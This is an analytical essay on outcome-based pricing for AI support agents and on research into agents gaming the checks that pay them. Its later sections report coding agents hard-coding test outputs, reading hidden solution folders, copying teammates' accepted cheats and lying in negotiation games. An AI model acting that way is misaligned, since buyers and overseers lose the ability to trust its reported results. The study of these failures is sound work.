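A seller paid by the result earns nothing when its agent reasons too little and fails, so it has less to gain from skimping on reasoning than a seller on a flat fee. But its income depends on how the contract defines a result. This kind of payment is most common in customer service, where Intercom, Zendesk, Salesforce and Sierra all charge for solved cases but define "solved" differently.

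### Who decides that a case is solved

| | Who or what decides | Does silence count? | Waiting period | If the customer comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom's Fin | Fixed rules | Yes, after an answer | Until the conversation times out | No charge, if it is the same conversation |
| Zendesk | Fixed rules, then a language model | Yes, if the model approves | 72 hours, or 2 hours by default for some agents | No charge if a person takes over within the waiting period |
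| Salesforce's Help Agent | Fixed rules | Yes, after two turns of messages | 2 hours for messages, 10 minutes for calls | No refund mentioned |
| Sierra | Criteria agreed with each buyer | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |

In all four cases the seller's own system does the counting.

Under the terms that Sher sets out, Intercom charges for Fin when a customer confirms that the answer worked or goes silent after an answer. Stripe wrongly describes Fin as charging only when the customer confirms. Intercom doesn't charge if Fin's last message was a question. But a buyer can have Fin collect some details before it passes a customer to a person, and if the customer asks for a person but goes silent while Fin is collecting those details, Intercom counts the conversation as resolved and charges for it.

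Salesforce began selling its Help Agent in July 2026 at $2 per resolution. Prasad Raje, the executive in charge of the product, defined a resolution for Martin in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*. The conversation must have at least two turns, the customer's final feedback must not be explicitly negative, and either the customer never moved on to a person or the final feedback was positive. Under that definition, Salesforce could still charge the buyer $2 when a customer praises the agent and then asks for a person, although it announced that it would not charge when a customer asks for a human. When Martin asked about a customer who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, Raje replied that "we have no visibility into why or what they do next".

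Zendesk adds a check in which a language model reads the transcript and decides whether the agent dealt with the request. According to Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, as it stood in March 2026, the check runs after 72 hours of inactivity for ordinary messaging agents. For buyers of the Advanced version, it runs two hours after the customer's first message unless they choose a longer period. Under that two-hour default, a customer who writes at 9:00 and gets the last answer at 10:50 has ten minutes to object. Candace Marshall, who markets Zendesk's AI products, presents the 72-hour window as a guarantee against paying for abandoned chats, but buyers who keep the two-hour default don't get that window.

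The Pricing Conundrum's *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice* goes a little too far in arguing that neither silence nor an automated check can tell a satisfied customer from one who has given up. A model can spot an answer that plainly missed the question, though not one that looks right but didn't solve the problem, because the transcript is the same whether or not the answer worked.

Sierra negotiates its definition of an outcome with each buyer. In *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*, it gives a resolved conversation, a saved cancellation and an extra sale as examples, and promises that "in most cases" it won't charge for escalated conversations. Sierra's *Platform Services Agreement* (2026) leaves the fees to an order form and makes the terms confidential, so outsiders can't see how a typical contract treats a customer who stops replying.

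When a customer comes back with the same problem, what the business is charged can depend on how they return. Intercom removes the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation, even in a later billing period, but not if they give up on the chat and phone the shop. Zendesk treats contacts through different channels as separate interactions, so one problem raised by chat and then by email could produce two charges.

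### The same 1,000 conversations, counted twice

In a hypothetical month, 1,000 customers contact a shop. The AI agent helps 550 of them, 250 of whom say so. Another 100 give up without saying anything, and 350 end up with a human agent. The table compares a rule that counts silence as success with a rule that has a language model check the silent cases first. The model is assumed to approve 95% of the silent cases in which the AI agent helped and 40% of those in which the customer gave up.

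| What happened | Conversations | Silence counts | Silence is checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer says the answer helped | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Customer leaves satisfied, in silence | 300 | 300 | 285 |
| Customer gives up, in silence | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| A person takes over | 350 | 0 | 0 |
| Charged as resolved | | 650 | 575 |
| Bill at $0.99 each | | $643.50 | $569.25 |

Counting the customers who gave up adds $99 to the bill. The shop pays $1.17 for each customer the agent helped, not the 99 cents per solved case it thinks it is paying. With the check, it pays about $1.04.

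The price per outcome can matter more than how an outcome is defined. The Pricing Conundrum puts Zendesk's rate at about $1.50 for buyers who commit to a volume in advance and $2 for those who don't. At $1.50, the stricter count costs $862.50, which is $219 more than the looser count at Fin's price.

Never counting silence as a result would be unfair to the seller, which would collect $247.50 and get nothing for 300 cases it had solved. It would have to charge $2.57 per confirmed case to earn what it earned before.

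The shop probably loses more in future profit than it overpaid. If ten of the 100 customers who gave up never buy again, and each would have brought in $50 of profit, the shop loses $500, about five times the overpayment.

### Fin's move from resolutions to outcomes

In April 2025, Fin's terms priced only resolutions. Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) announced on March 12, 2026 that "resolutions" would become "outcomes", which widened what the company could bill for. My AskAI, a competitor that charges for every ticket its agent handles, dates the change to late 2025 in *What is Outcome-Based Pricing?* (2026). That date appears to be wrong, though Intercom may have offered the new terms to some customers before the announcement.

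Intercom now also charges 99 cents when Fin completes a procedure that the buyer has designed to end with a handoff to an employee. For instance, Fin might gather the facts about a disputed payment and pass the case to an employee for approval. Intercom argues that company policy often requires that approval, and that Fin has done most of the work by then. The buyer pays for both Fin and the employee. If 100 of the shop's 350 transfers were of this kind, its bill would rise from $643.50 to $742.50.

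Under Fin's terms, a transfer is billable if the buyer wrote the instruction for it in a procedure and free if the buyer wrote it in the general escalation rules. Two shops that transfer the same customers for the same reasons could therefore get different bills.

### Keeping customers away from people

The seller usually earns 99 cents if a frustrated customer leaves and nothing if the customer reaches a person. An agent that offered one more help article or asked for one more order number before each transfer would lead some customers to leave. If 50 of the 350 transferred customers gave up instead, the seller would collect another $49.50 at almost no cost.

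The buyer's service manager may also want fewer transfers to human staff, because they reduce the number of staff needed and any lost customers appear in someone else's figures. So a contract that rewards avoiding transfers doesn't necessarily set the seller against the person who signs it.

The wider definition of an outcome weakens this incentive for transfers that buyers build into procedures, since Intercom now gets paid for them. Fin also hands over by default when it detects frustration, even though Intercom then loses the fee.

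There seem to be no public figures on how often customers tried to reach a person and failed, before or after a seller adopted outcome pricing. The incentive is clear from the contracts, but nobody has shown that a seller has acted on it.

### Closing the case early

A short waiting period favours the seller because customers may need days to find out that an answer didn't solve their problem. Marshall, criticising Zendesk's rivals, describes a customer who asks about a refund and is told only that refunds take five to seven business days. The customer can't know within 72 hours whether the money will arrive, let alone within two hours. Under Fin's terms, the seller charges for silence after an answer but not after a question, so it could also raise its count by having its agent give a definite-sounding answer when another question would have been more useful.

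The evidence here consists of complaints. *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!* (2024) is a thread that a Zendesk employee started on the company's forum. In May 2024, a customer complained there that at least half of the counted resolutions were false. That is one customer's estimate, and Zendesk wasn't yet billing for automated resolutions, because it didn't introduce prices for them until August. In October, an employee replied that customers should not pay when the agent fails to solve the issue and that Zendesk had gone to great lengths to make its counts accurate, but gave no error rate.

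In May 2026, Zendesk dropped one doubtful charge, for automatic replies that its agents send based on a message's apparent subject or mood (*Announcing changes to AI agent reporting*, 2026). Under the March 2026 rules, such a reply counted as a resolution if nobody responded for 72 hours, and the rules didn't mention checking the transcript in these cases.

The same announcement split resolutions into "contained" ones, where no person was involved, and "verified" ones, where further signals suggest that the customer was satisfied. Zendesk charges only for verified resolutions but now includes both kinds in its headline resolution rate. For a shop with 450 verified and 150 contained resolutions in 1,000 conversations, that rate would rise from 45% to 60% with no change in service. If the shop used the new rate to forecast its bill at $1.50 per resolution, it would budget $900 but owe only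 $675.

The most useful evidence would be the share of "resolved" customers who contacted the company again about the same problem, through any channel. Intercom and Salesforce publish resolution rates but don't seem to publish this figure. No public satisfaction data separates customers who confirmed a resolution from those who just stopped writing.

### Choosing the easy cases

Fin costs 99 cents whether it resets a password or fixes a billing error. Say a password question costs the seller 10 cents to attempt and the agent solves 90% of them. The seller makes an average of 79 cents per attempt. If a billing error costs 40 cents to attempt and the agent solves 20% of them, the seller loses an average of 20 cents per attempt, so it would do better to pass billing errors straight to a person.

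A seller paid per outcome can have reason to skip attempts that are worthwhile for the buyer. My AskAI cites a rule of thumb that a ticket handled by staff costs a software company $5 to $12. At $5, a 20% chance of avoiding that cost is worth a dollar to the buyer, well above the 40 cents of computing. But a seller paid 99 cents for a success needs about a 40% chance of success to break even.

This works against the temptation to hold on to customers. A seller looking only at its margin would hand over cases that are expensive to attempt and keep cheap ones where the customer might stop replying.

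A contract could set higher prices for harder cases. Sierra acknowledges that a quick answer differs from a problem that would take a technician 20 minutes, though it doesn't publish its prices. But if the agent sorts the cases, its vendor has an incentive to have it put more of them in the higher-priced category. When Fin handles sales enquiries, Intercom charges $9.99 for a prospect who meets the buyer's criteria and $0.99 for one who doesn't. The buyer writes the criteria, but Fin applies them, and Intercom earns about ten times as much if Fin decides that a borderline prospect meets them.

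It is hard to tell whether sellers favour easy cases in practice. Intercom reports that Fin's average resolution rate has risen every month, to 67%, while the questions it handles have become more complex. Salesforce says its agent resolved 70% of 4.3 million inquiries on its own help site. Neither company breaks its figure down by difficulty, and each uses its own definition of resolved.

### Cases that would have solved themselves

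Some customers would have been fine without the agent, such as those who ask where a parcel is an hour before it arrives or who would have found the answer on the help page. The seller still gets paid for these cases if the agent says anything relevant, and they cost the least to handle. A seller could attract more of them by making the chat window pop up sooner. Fin's terms limit this a little, because Intercom doesn't charge when a customer opens a message from Fin but never replies.

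Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many billed resolutions would have happened without the agent. To get one, a company would have to withhold the agent from some customers at random and see how many still needed help.

My AskAI also complains that buyers pay for improvements they made themselves. One of its customers, the retailer Edel Optics, connected its customer data to the agent and raised the resolution rate by about 50 percentage points. On 4,000 tickets a month, that is about 2,000 more resolutions. A seller charging $1.50 per resolution would have billed Edel Optics about $3,000 more a month.

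But those 2,000 resolutions would also have saved at least $10,000 in staff costs, by My AskAI's own rule of thumb. Edel Optics would still have saved far more than it paid, though part of the gain would have gone to a seller that did little to produce it. My AskAI also has an interest in the argument, and it concedes that its own customers pay for the tickets its agent fails to solve.

### What the sellers say in reply

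Sierra responds that outcome pricing aligns the two companies' interests, since it gets paid only when it completes a task. Raje says much the same for Salesforce. This is true of failures that somebody notices, but when a customer leaves quietly, the failure counts as a success under the definition before either company looks at it.

Intercom lets buyers list every conversation they paid for, and in May 2026 Zendesk added a table showing which tickets it had counted. A shop could read 50 silent cases a month and judge for itself whether they were resolved. It is less clear what happens if the shop disagrees with the count. Salesforce offers transcripts in a dispute so that the buyer can check that it applied the rules correctly. If the rules count a closed tab as a resolution, the transcript will confirm that Salesforce was right to count it.

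Sierra's buyers have 30 days after the invoice to dispute it, and payments are otherwise mostly non-refundable. By February 2026, Zendesk's Advanced customers could no longer define their own resolution states. Zendesk said it removed the option because its own measure shows whether the agent dealt with the query. Zendesk also bills by that measure, though it may well be better than the ones customers defined.

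Reputation gives sellers a reason to be careful, and they compete over definitions. Marshall accuses unnamed rivals of billing for instant transfers and for unanswered messages that the company itself sent. Fin's terms rule out both, except for transfers that buyers build into procedures. Zendesk's critics can in turn point to the two-hour default. These arguments help buyers who read them, and definitions are at least easier to compare than the amount of reasoning behind an answer.

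Renewal also matters, but how much depends on the contract. Sierra's agreement renews for 12 months at a time unless one side gives 30 days' notice, so a buyer that discovers a problem in the second month may have to wait most of a year to leave. Minimum commitments also weaken the link between payment and results. Companies that use Fin with another firm's help-desk software must pay for at least 50 resolutions a month, and unused ones don't carry over. If Fin resolves only 20 cases in a month, each costs $2.48.

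### What a resolution costs the seller

Intercom priced Fin at $0.99 per resolution although it forecast that each one would cost $1.21, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026) in *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing*. Intercom's chief executive, Eoghan McCabe, has said that the company "took a hit on each resolution at the start" and later reached margins typical of software.

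The seller is paid only for resolutions, so that revenue also has to cover the cost of failed attempts. Its cost per resolution is therefore the cost per attempt divided by the share of attempts that count as resolved. The costs in the table are invented. The first row shows one combination of cost per attempt and resolution rate that gives $1.21 per resolution, and the other two rows use Fin's current resolution rate of 67%.

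| Cost per attempt | Resolved | Cost per resolution | Gross profit at $0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cents | 33% | $1.21 | −22 cents |
| 40 cents | 67% | 60 cents | 39 cents |
| 10 cents | 67% | 15 cents | 84 cents |

Doubling the success rate halves the cost of each resolution, even if the models get no cheaper. When model prices fall, a seller with a fixed outcome price keeps the whole saving. Fin costs 99 cents per resolution, as it did at its launch in 2023.

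The definition also affects the seller's margin. In the 1,000-case example, attempts at 10 cents each cost the seller $100, which leaves a gross profit of $543.50. Customers who gave up account for $99 of that profit, or 18%. A seller that tightened its definition would lose revenue, but its computing costs would stay the same.

Competition should eventually pass some of the savings on to buyers. The Pricing Conundrum reports that in April 2026 HubSpot, which sells marketing and customer-service software, switched from charging $1 for each conversation its agent handled to charging $0.50 for each one it resolved. For the shop with 650 counted resolutions, that would cut the bill from $1,000 to $325. But Salesforce entered the market three months later at four times HubSpot's price and about twice Fin's. Salesforce has also agreed to buy Fin's maker, which would leave one fewer independent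 competitor.

### OpenAI's offer, and how common the practice is

In 2026 OpenAI began letting some large customers pay only when its AI completes a task, such as handling a support request, according to The Information's late-August report, *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*. 机器之心's *OpenAI新付费方式* (2026), a Chinese account of the story, notes that the report relies on one person with direct knowledge. Neither article gives a price or explains who decides that a task is complete.

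Intercom paid OpenAI for tokens whether or not Fin solved the case, so OpenAI profited from Fin's failures as well as its successes. Under the arrangement, OpenAI would sell the result itself, so a failed attempt would use OpenAI's own computing and earn nothing. Like any other outcome seller, OpenAI would then have a reason to use the cheapest model that will produce an acceptable result, and it would know better than the customer which model that is.

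Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI and runs Sierra, predicted in July that companies would focus more on outcome-based pricing within 12 months (Chang, 2026, *OpenAI chair says enterprise AI will shift from token costs to outcomes*). He may be right, but his business depends on that shift.

Outcome-based pricing is a minority practice for now. Rike and Buchanan report that in a 2026 survey by the investment firm ICONIQ, 23% of companies that build AI products used it, up from 18% six months earlier. The rise could be partly chance if the survey was small. The figure is also a share of companies, not of revenue, so a firm that prices one product by outcome and the rest by subscription may count as much as one that prices everything by outcome.

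## Passing the check without doing the job

A buyer and a seller can more easily agree on whether a program passes a test than on whether a silent customer was satisfied, because either of them can rerun the test. Someone buying software written by an AI agent could write 50 tests, run them in seconds and pay only if the program passes them all. But the tests cover only the cases someone thought to include.

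Suppose a shop wants a program that calculates refunds. Customers get back what they paid (the price minus any voucher), less 10% if they have opened the item. The shop supplies three tests, all for a $50 item. The table shows two faulty programs that pass all three.

| $50 item | Correct refund | Program with stored answers | Program with separate deductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test: unopened, no voucher | $50 | $50 | $50 |
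| Test: opened, no voucher | $45 | $45 | $45 |
| Test: unopened, $10 voucher | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| New order: opened, $10 voucher | $36 | no answer | $35 |

One program only contains the answers to the three tests. The other is a genuine attempt that mistakenly takes the 10% off the full price instead of what the customer paid. A contract that pays for passing the tests pays the same for either program as for a correct one. The shop could add a fourth test, but a program with 20 yes-or-no conditions has more than a million combinations to test.

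The program with stored answers is a case of reward hacking, because it gets a full score without calculating anything. It is also an extreme form of the multitask problem, in which workers put their effort into the measured part of a job.

### Programs that pass and don't work

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming jobs, ranging from a small file reader to the core of an operating system. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A second, hidden set tested the features in combination. The hidden tests added no new requirements, and a reference program passed both sets.

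The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate on the held-back tests was 43 to 48 percentage points lower. The gap tended to grow with the size of the job. The largest gap was 21 points on jobs where the reference program had under 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points on jobs where it had over 25,000.

One agent had to write a compiler, which translates source code into instructions a computer can run. It wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-back ones. Later in the same run, it produced a program that stored the expected outputs of the visible tests, and this passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-back ones. The software directing the run kept whichever version scored higher on the visible tests, so it kept the fake. A buyer who paid according to those tests would also have paid more for the fake.

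Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare, so "reward hacking", their term for the whole gap, is too broad. More often, as in the refund program with separate deductions, features that worked alone failed when combined. For this reason, one agent's database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-back ones. Letting agents see tests that combined features cut the gap on the database job from 35 points to 9, but raised it by 25 points on the compiler.

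### Tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) separates cheating from error by altering tests so that they contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a program that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires the program to classify 7 as not prime. The researchers told the agents to follow the instructions, so any agent whose program passed had disobeyed them.

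GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks in one set of realistic software repairs, but only 2.9% in a comparable set of short programming problems. On another set of short problems, telling GPT-5 to stop and point out any flawed tests reduced its cheating rate to 1%, from 92% under a looser instruction. The same change reduced the rate for o3, an older OpenAI model, from over 85% to 33%.

Giving the agent a formal way to hand a faulty task to a person also reduced cheating, from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 on one set of repairs, but by much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Under an outcome contract, the seller usually earns nothing when its agent hands over a task, even if the agent is right that the tests are wrong, so the seller may lose revenue by giving its agent this option.

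Sellers try to raise their success rate by allowing repeated attempts. Averaged over the models, repeated attempts raised honest success on the original repairs from 80% to 83%, but also raised cheating on the altered ones from 33% to 38%.

Newer models still take shortcuts. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) left the solution and tests for each of 89 computing tasks in a folder the agent could open, and recorded whether it did. The table shows how often five models opened the files.

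| Model | No warning | General warning against shortcuts | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

The rates without a warning are weak evidence of cheating. A notice in the folder explained what the files were for but did not forbid reading them. On one task, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them. The middle column is closest to a real purchase, because a buyer can forbid shortcuts in general but rarely knows which ones exist. Agents opened the files more often on harder tasks, where a seller who charges per outcome is most likely to go unpaid.

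A model's cheating rate on one test does little to predict its rate on another. Four of these models cheated on 78–100% of the tasks when Roth and colleagues ran them on ImpossibleBench. The same four cheated at most 2% of the time on *EvilGenie* (2025), a set of programming problems in which agents can store answers or edit the tests. GLM-5.2 opened the forbidden files most often of the four but cheated least on ImpossibleBench.

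Cheating was less common when agents could do the job honestly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models jobs such as searching logs and building data reports, all of which they could do properly. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Closing loopholes, for example by removing access to the grader's files, cut exploits by 87.7% without making the agents less successful.

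### How an accepted cheat spreads

Sellers increasingly run several agents that can read each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether cheating spreads between such agents. Its 17 experiments, with designs and predictions registered in advance, used 20,111 agents, counting a model session once for each round it worked. The agents worked on ImpossibleBench problems in which one test was wrong. Their instructions forbade them to write code to fit the tests and allowed them to stop and explain the problem instead.

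When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Other Luna agents worked in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, which labelled code that passed the tests as accepted. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A single accepted cheat in the record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

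Rejecting a cheat only partly protected against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. In another, the cheating rate fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat. The agents seem to have treated acceptance as permission, but the record also gave them an example of a cheat that worked when every honest program failed.

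Warnings from honest teammates worked best before a cheat had been accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabeled in the record, and 82% did if it was marked as accepted. A seller that lets its agents reuse any code that passes the check could therefore find it hard to remove a bad example later.

Some agents cheated without an example to copy. Luna agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and in 4 of 68 without it. That sentence closely resembles the terms of an outcome contract, though it doesn't mention money. A seller might include one like it simply to tell the agent what the customer requires.

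The experiments exaggerate how often agents would cheat in ordinary work, because no honest program could pass and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70% compared with 32%). But in networks of 256 agents, where cheating had spread from neighbour to neighbour on one problem, every agent followed the rule on the next.

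Something similar happened without a planted cheat when 100 agents at Google DeepMind were working on mathematical proofs that a computer checked. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the system added every accepted proof to a shared library, where agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent proofs.

### Training rewards and invoices

These experiments show that models exploit measures of success, but they don't show that outcome contracts cause this, because no customer was billed for the work. A developer's training rewards change the model directly, while a buyer's payment affects it only through what the company does.

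Some evidence suggests that training rewards affect how often models use exploits. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from examples, used exploits in 0.6% of runs, compared with 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement from rewarded attempts. The models' later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement.

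Developers use automatic checks in training because they are cheap and fast, regardless of how the finished model will be priced. A coding agent sold by the token may therefore have the same habits as one sold by the result, though their sellers have different incentives to correct those habits.

Suppose a seller earns $5 for each program that passes the buyer's tests. Out of 100 jobs, its agent passes 70 honestly and ten by cheating. The seller collects $400, and would lose $50 of that if it stopped the cheating and the agent failed those ten jobs. A seller paid by the token would lose nothing by stopping it, and might earn more if the honest attempts took longer. The outcome seller's incentive to allow cheating is stronger if it also trains its agent on the event it bills for, as Intercom did with resolutions.

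### Telling a model about money

A seller could also tell the model about the payment, but promising a reward seems to have no effect by itself. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models eight kinds of short task, such as adding numbers, decoding letters and solving small sudokus. The models got 68.6% right when offered 50 cents per correct answer and 68.1% when told there was no pay. Some tasks were too easy to leave room for improvement, but the models solved only about a quarter of the sudokus, so easy tasks alone don't explain the lack of an effect.

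Direct requests can improve a model's work, so Belotti and colleagues go too far in suggesting that a model always makes its greatest possible effort. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of different groups of people, to learn which outcomes each preferred. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund one of these outcomes if its essay, translation or other text won a competition.

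The AI judges couldn't see what was at stake. They preferred the text written for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the instructions stressed the importance of performing well, the judges preferred the resulting text 76.8% of the time, and the improvement was clear in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. A seller would therefore get better work by telling the model that good performance matters than by offering it a reward.

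*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) compared offering incentives in words with providing more resources. In 240 runs with two models on 60 personal-assistant tasks, the verbal incentives had no detectable effect. Extra resources, such as a stronger model or more time to reason, raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost.

If an ordinary attempt costs 1 cent, the better-resourced one costs 4.8 cents. Spending the extra 3.8 cents on each attempt produces 40 more successes per hundred, so a seller paid by the result gains only if each success earns more than 9.5 cents. This supports one way that payment can affect behaviour, which is through the seller's choice of model and effort level, even if the model doesn't know about the contract. Su also simulated a reward system that reduced false claims of success, but that result depends on rules Su wrote for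 how the simulated agent responds.

Models can respond to pay when it is part of a choice with stated costs. In the game in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, an agent could earn 0.35 points by doing its own small job, or pay to look up a danger that threatened its partner. Looking it up let the team succeed, which was worth one point, shared between the two. The agent therefore gained from helping when

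its share of the point > 0.35 + the cost of looking

If looking took away 0.10 points, a model needed a share above 45% to gain from helping. GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when its share was five percentage points below the threshold and always helped when it was five above. Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra also switched close to the threshold. But Claude Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the cases where helping would lose it points, even though it answered every question about the payoffs correctly.

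*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) found a similar effect from penalties built into a game's scoring. Pairs of agents divided a pot according to how much each said it was worth to them, so an agent could gain by lying. Deducting points for a false statement reduced lying, and had about twice the effect of instructions that forbade or permitted manipulation. In another game, where the researchers only described the incentive in words, it had about a third of the effect of the instructions. The scored penalty barely affected the one Llama model they tested.

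A seller can also tune its agent's instructions to raise the measured result. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, an automatic system rewrote the instructions for another model, Muse Spark 1.1, to improve its score. The team's success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, but the share of cases in which the agents looked up the danger fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The new instructions relied on a pattern in where the dangers usually were. A buyer paying for each success would have seen a perfect record until that pattern changed, when success fell to 12.5% in one version of the game and to zero in another.

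That result, like the effect of the sentence about acceptance in Vaid's experiments, supports the idea that payment terms can affect an agent's behavior through product design, since the seller writes the agent's instructions. The DeepSeek comparison gives weaker support to the idea that they can do so through training. None of these experiments tested whether sellers misreport usage or varied a real company's contract to measure the effect.

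*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) assumes that an AI agent cares directly about both its firm's profit and a score, such as passing an evaluation. In its model, the agent spends less computing power on the score when useful work becomes more profitable. Market prices can restrain an agent this way only if it values profit. The experiments with promised rewards give little reason to think that current AI models do, unless someone builds profit into their instructions or training.

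### People paid by results

People who run public programmes have faced similar incentives. Under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, about 600 local agencies in the United States trained people on low incomes. Agencies could receive extra funding if they met performance standards, such as a target for the share of trainees who had a job when they left the programme. The money went into the agency's budget, not to the staff as bonuses.

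Agencies had some control over when a trainee officially left. Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, compared the dates on which trainees finished training with the dates on which agencies recorded their results. Agencies tended to record trainees with jobs promptly and to wait up to about 90 days to record those still looking for work. Courty and Marschke also found signs that managing the dates this way took resources away from training.

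Suppose 50 of 100 trainees have a job on the day training ends. Over the next 90 days, ten of them lose their jobs and ten others find one. The employment rate is 50% at both the start and the end of that period, but an agency that picks the most favorable day for each person reports 60%.

Agencies could also raise their results by choosing applicants who were likely to find work anyway. Anderson, Burkhauser and Raymond (1993), in *The Effect of Creaming on Placement Rates under the Job Training Partnership Act*, compared trainees in Tennessee with a survey sample of eligible people. They estimated that if the trainees had been selected at random from those eligible, the share who found jobs would have been about 62% instead of about 71%. Part of that difference may reflect who applied rather than whom the staff chose.

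*What Do Bureaucrats Do?* (Heckman, Smith and Taber, 1996) found that staff at a training centre in Corpus Christi, Texas, favoured applicants with poorer job prospects, even though this made the standards harder to meet. Staff at a company selling AI agents may have similar scruples, but the agent will apply their selection rule to every case.

The standards were meant to reward training that made a lasting difference. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) tested whether they did, using data from an experiment at 16 sites that randomly offered or refused the programme to about 20,000 applicants. The difference in later earnings between the two groups measured what the programme had added. The short-term results that agencies were judged on were only weakly related to gains over the following 18 to 30 months, and sometimes the relationship was negative.

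Under the standards, someone who would have found a job without training counted as a success, though the programme had added nothing. Heckman and colleagues also found that choosing more employable applicants had little effect on the programme's total benefit, because people's job prospects were a poor guide to how much they would gain. The larger problem was that the government rewarded agencies for results that revealed little about whether the training worked.

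## Inspection, refunds and mixed contracts

A buyer who pays for passed tests can inspect some of the passing work more closely and take back the fee if the work is worthless. This removes the incentive to cheat if the seller expects to lose as much in refunds as it would gain by cheating.

In the earlier model, a seller earning $1 per success used about 7,600 tokens per job, succeeded 88% of the time and made about 80 cents per job. Suppose the seller could instead take a 1,000-token shortcut, such as storing the answers to the buyer's tests. The shortcut passes 90% of the time but is worth nothing to the buyer. It brings in an average of 90 cents per job and costs one cent in tokens, so the seller makes 89 cents.

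### How often to inspect

If the buyer inspects passed jobs at random, the smallest share that removes the gain is

share inspected = extra profit from the shortcut ÷ (chance it passes × chance that inspection detects it × amount the seller then loses)

The extra profit is 8.6 cents per job. If inspection always detects the shortcut and the seller refunds the $1, the buyer has to inspect 8.6 ÷ 90, or about 9.6%, of passed jobs. The last two columns of the table show the cost of inspection spread over all of an honest seller's jobs.

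| Inspection | Seller loses | Share inspected | Cost per job at $0.30 an inspection | Cost per job at $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always detects the shortcut | $1 refund | 9.6% | 2.5 cents | 42 cents |
| Always detects it | Refund and $1 penalty | 4.8% | 1.3 cents | 21 cents |
| Detects it half the time | $1 refund | 19% | 5 cents | 84 cents |
| Always detects it, but rejects 5% of honest work | $1 refund | 10% | 2.7 cents | 44 cents |

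Before inspection costs, this buyer gains 88 cents per job. A 30-cent inspection hardly reduces that gain, but a $5 inspection that misses half the shortcuts nearly eliminates it.

Wrongly rejecting a little honest work barely changes the rate. But if an inspector rejects honest work as often as shortcuts, no amount of inspection helps, because cheating costs the seller nothing extra.

A low fee makes inspection less effective because the seller has less to refund. At 21 cents per success, the price that suited this buyer best when nobody could cheat, the buyer would have to inspect 29% of passed jobs. The required rate also rises steeply when the agent can't do the job honestly, because the shortcut then earns 89 cents where an honest seller would earn nothing. A refund alone removes that gain only if the buyer inspects 99% of passed jobs. With a $9 penalty on top of the refund, inspecting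 10% would be enough.

Larger penalties seem to make inspection almost free. With a $99 penalty, the buyer could inspect just one passed job in a thousand. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for bonuses. The buyer can always save money by inspecting less often and paying more when an inspection goes well, so there is no cheapest contract. They regard such contracts as impractical because the seller would depend on an enormous payment that almost never comes. If an inspection can only reduce the payment, a best contract exists, but random inspection may save much less. In one of their numerical examples, it cut the buyer's total cost by only 3%.

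The buyer also has to keep inspecting even when there seems to be no need. If each inspection costs 30 cents and recovers $1 when it finds a shortcut, inspecting pays for itself only when at least 30% of passed jobs are shortcuts. So a buyer who trusts the seller is tempted to stop, and a seller who expects the buyer to stop can start taking shortcuts. The buyer can make the threat of inspection more believable by writing the inspection rate into the contract or paying an outside inspector in advance.

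### A free check before a costly one

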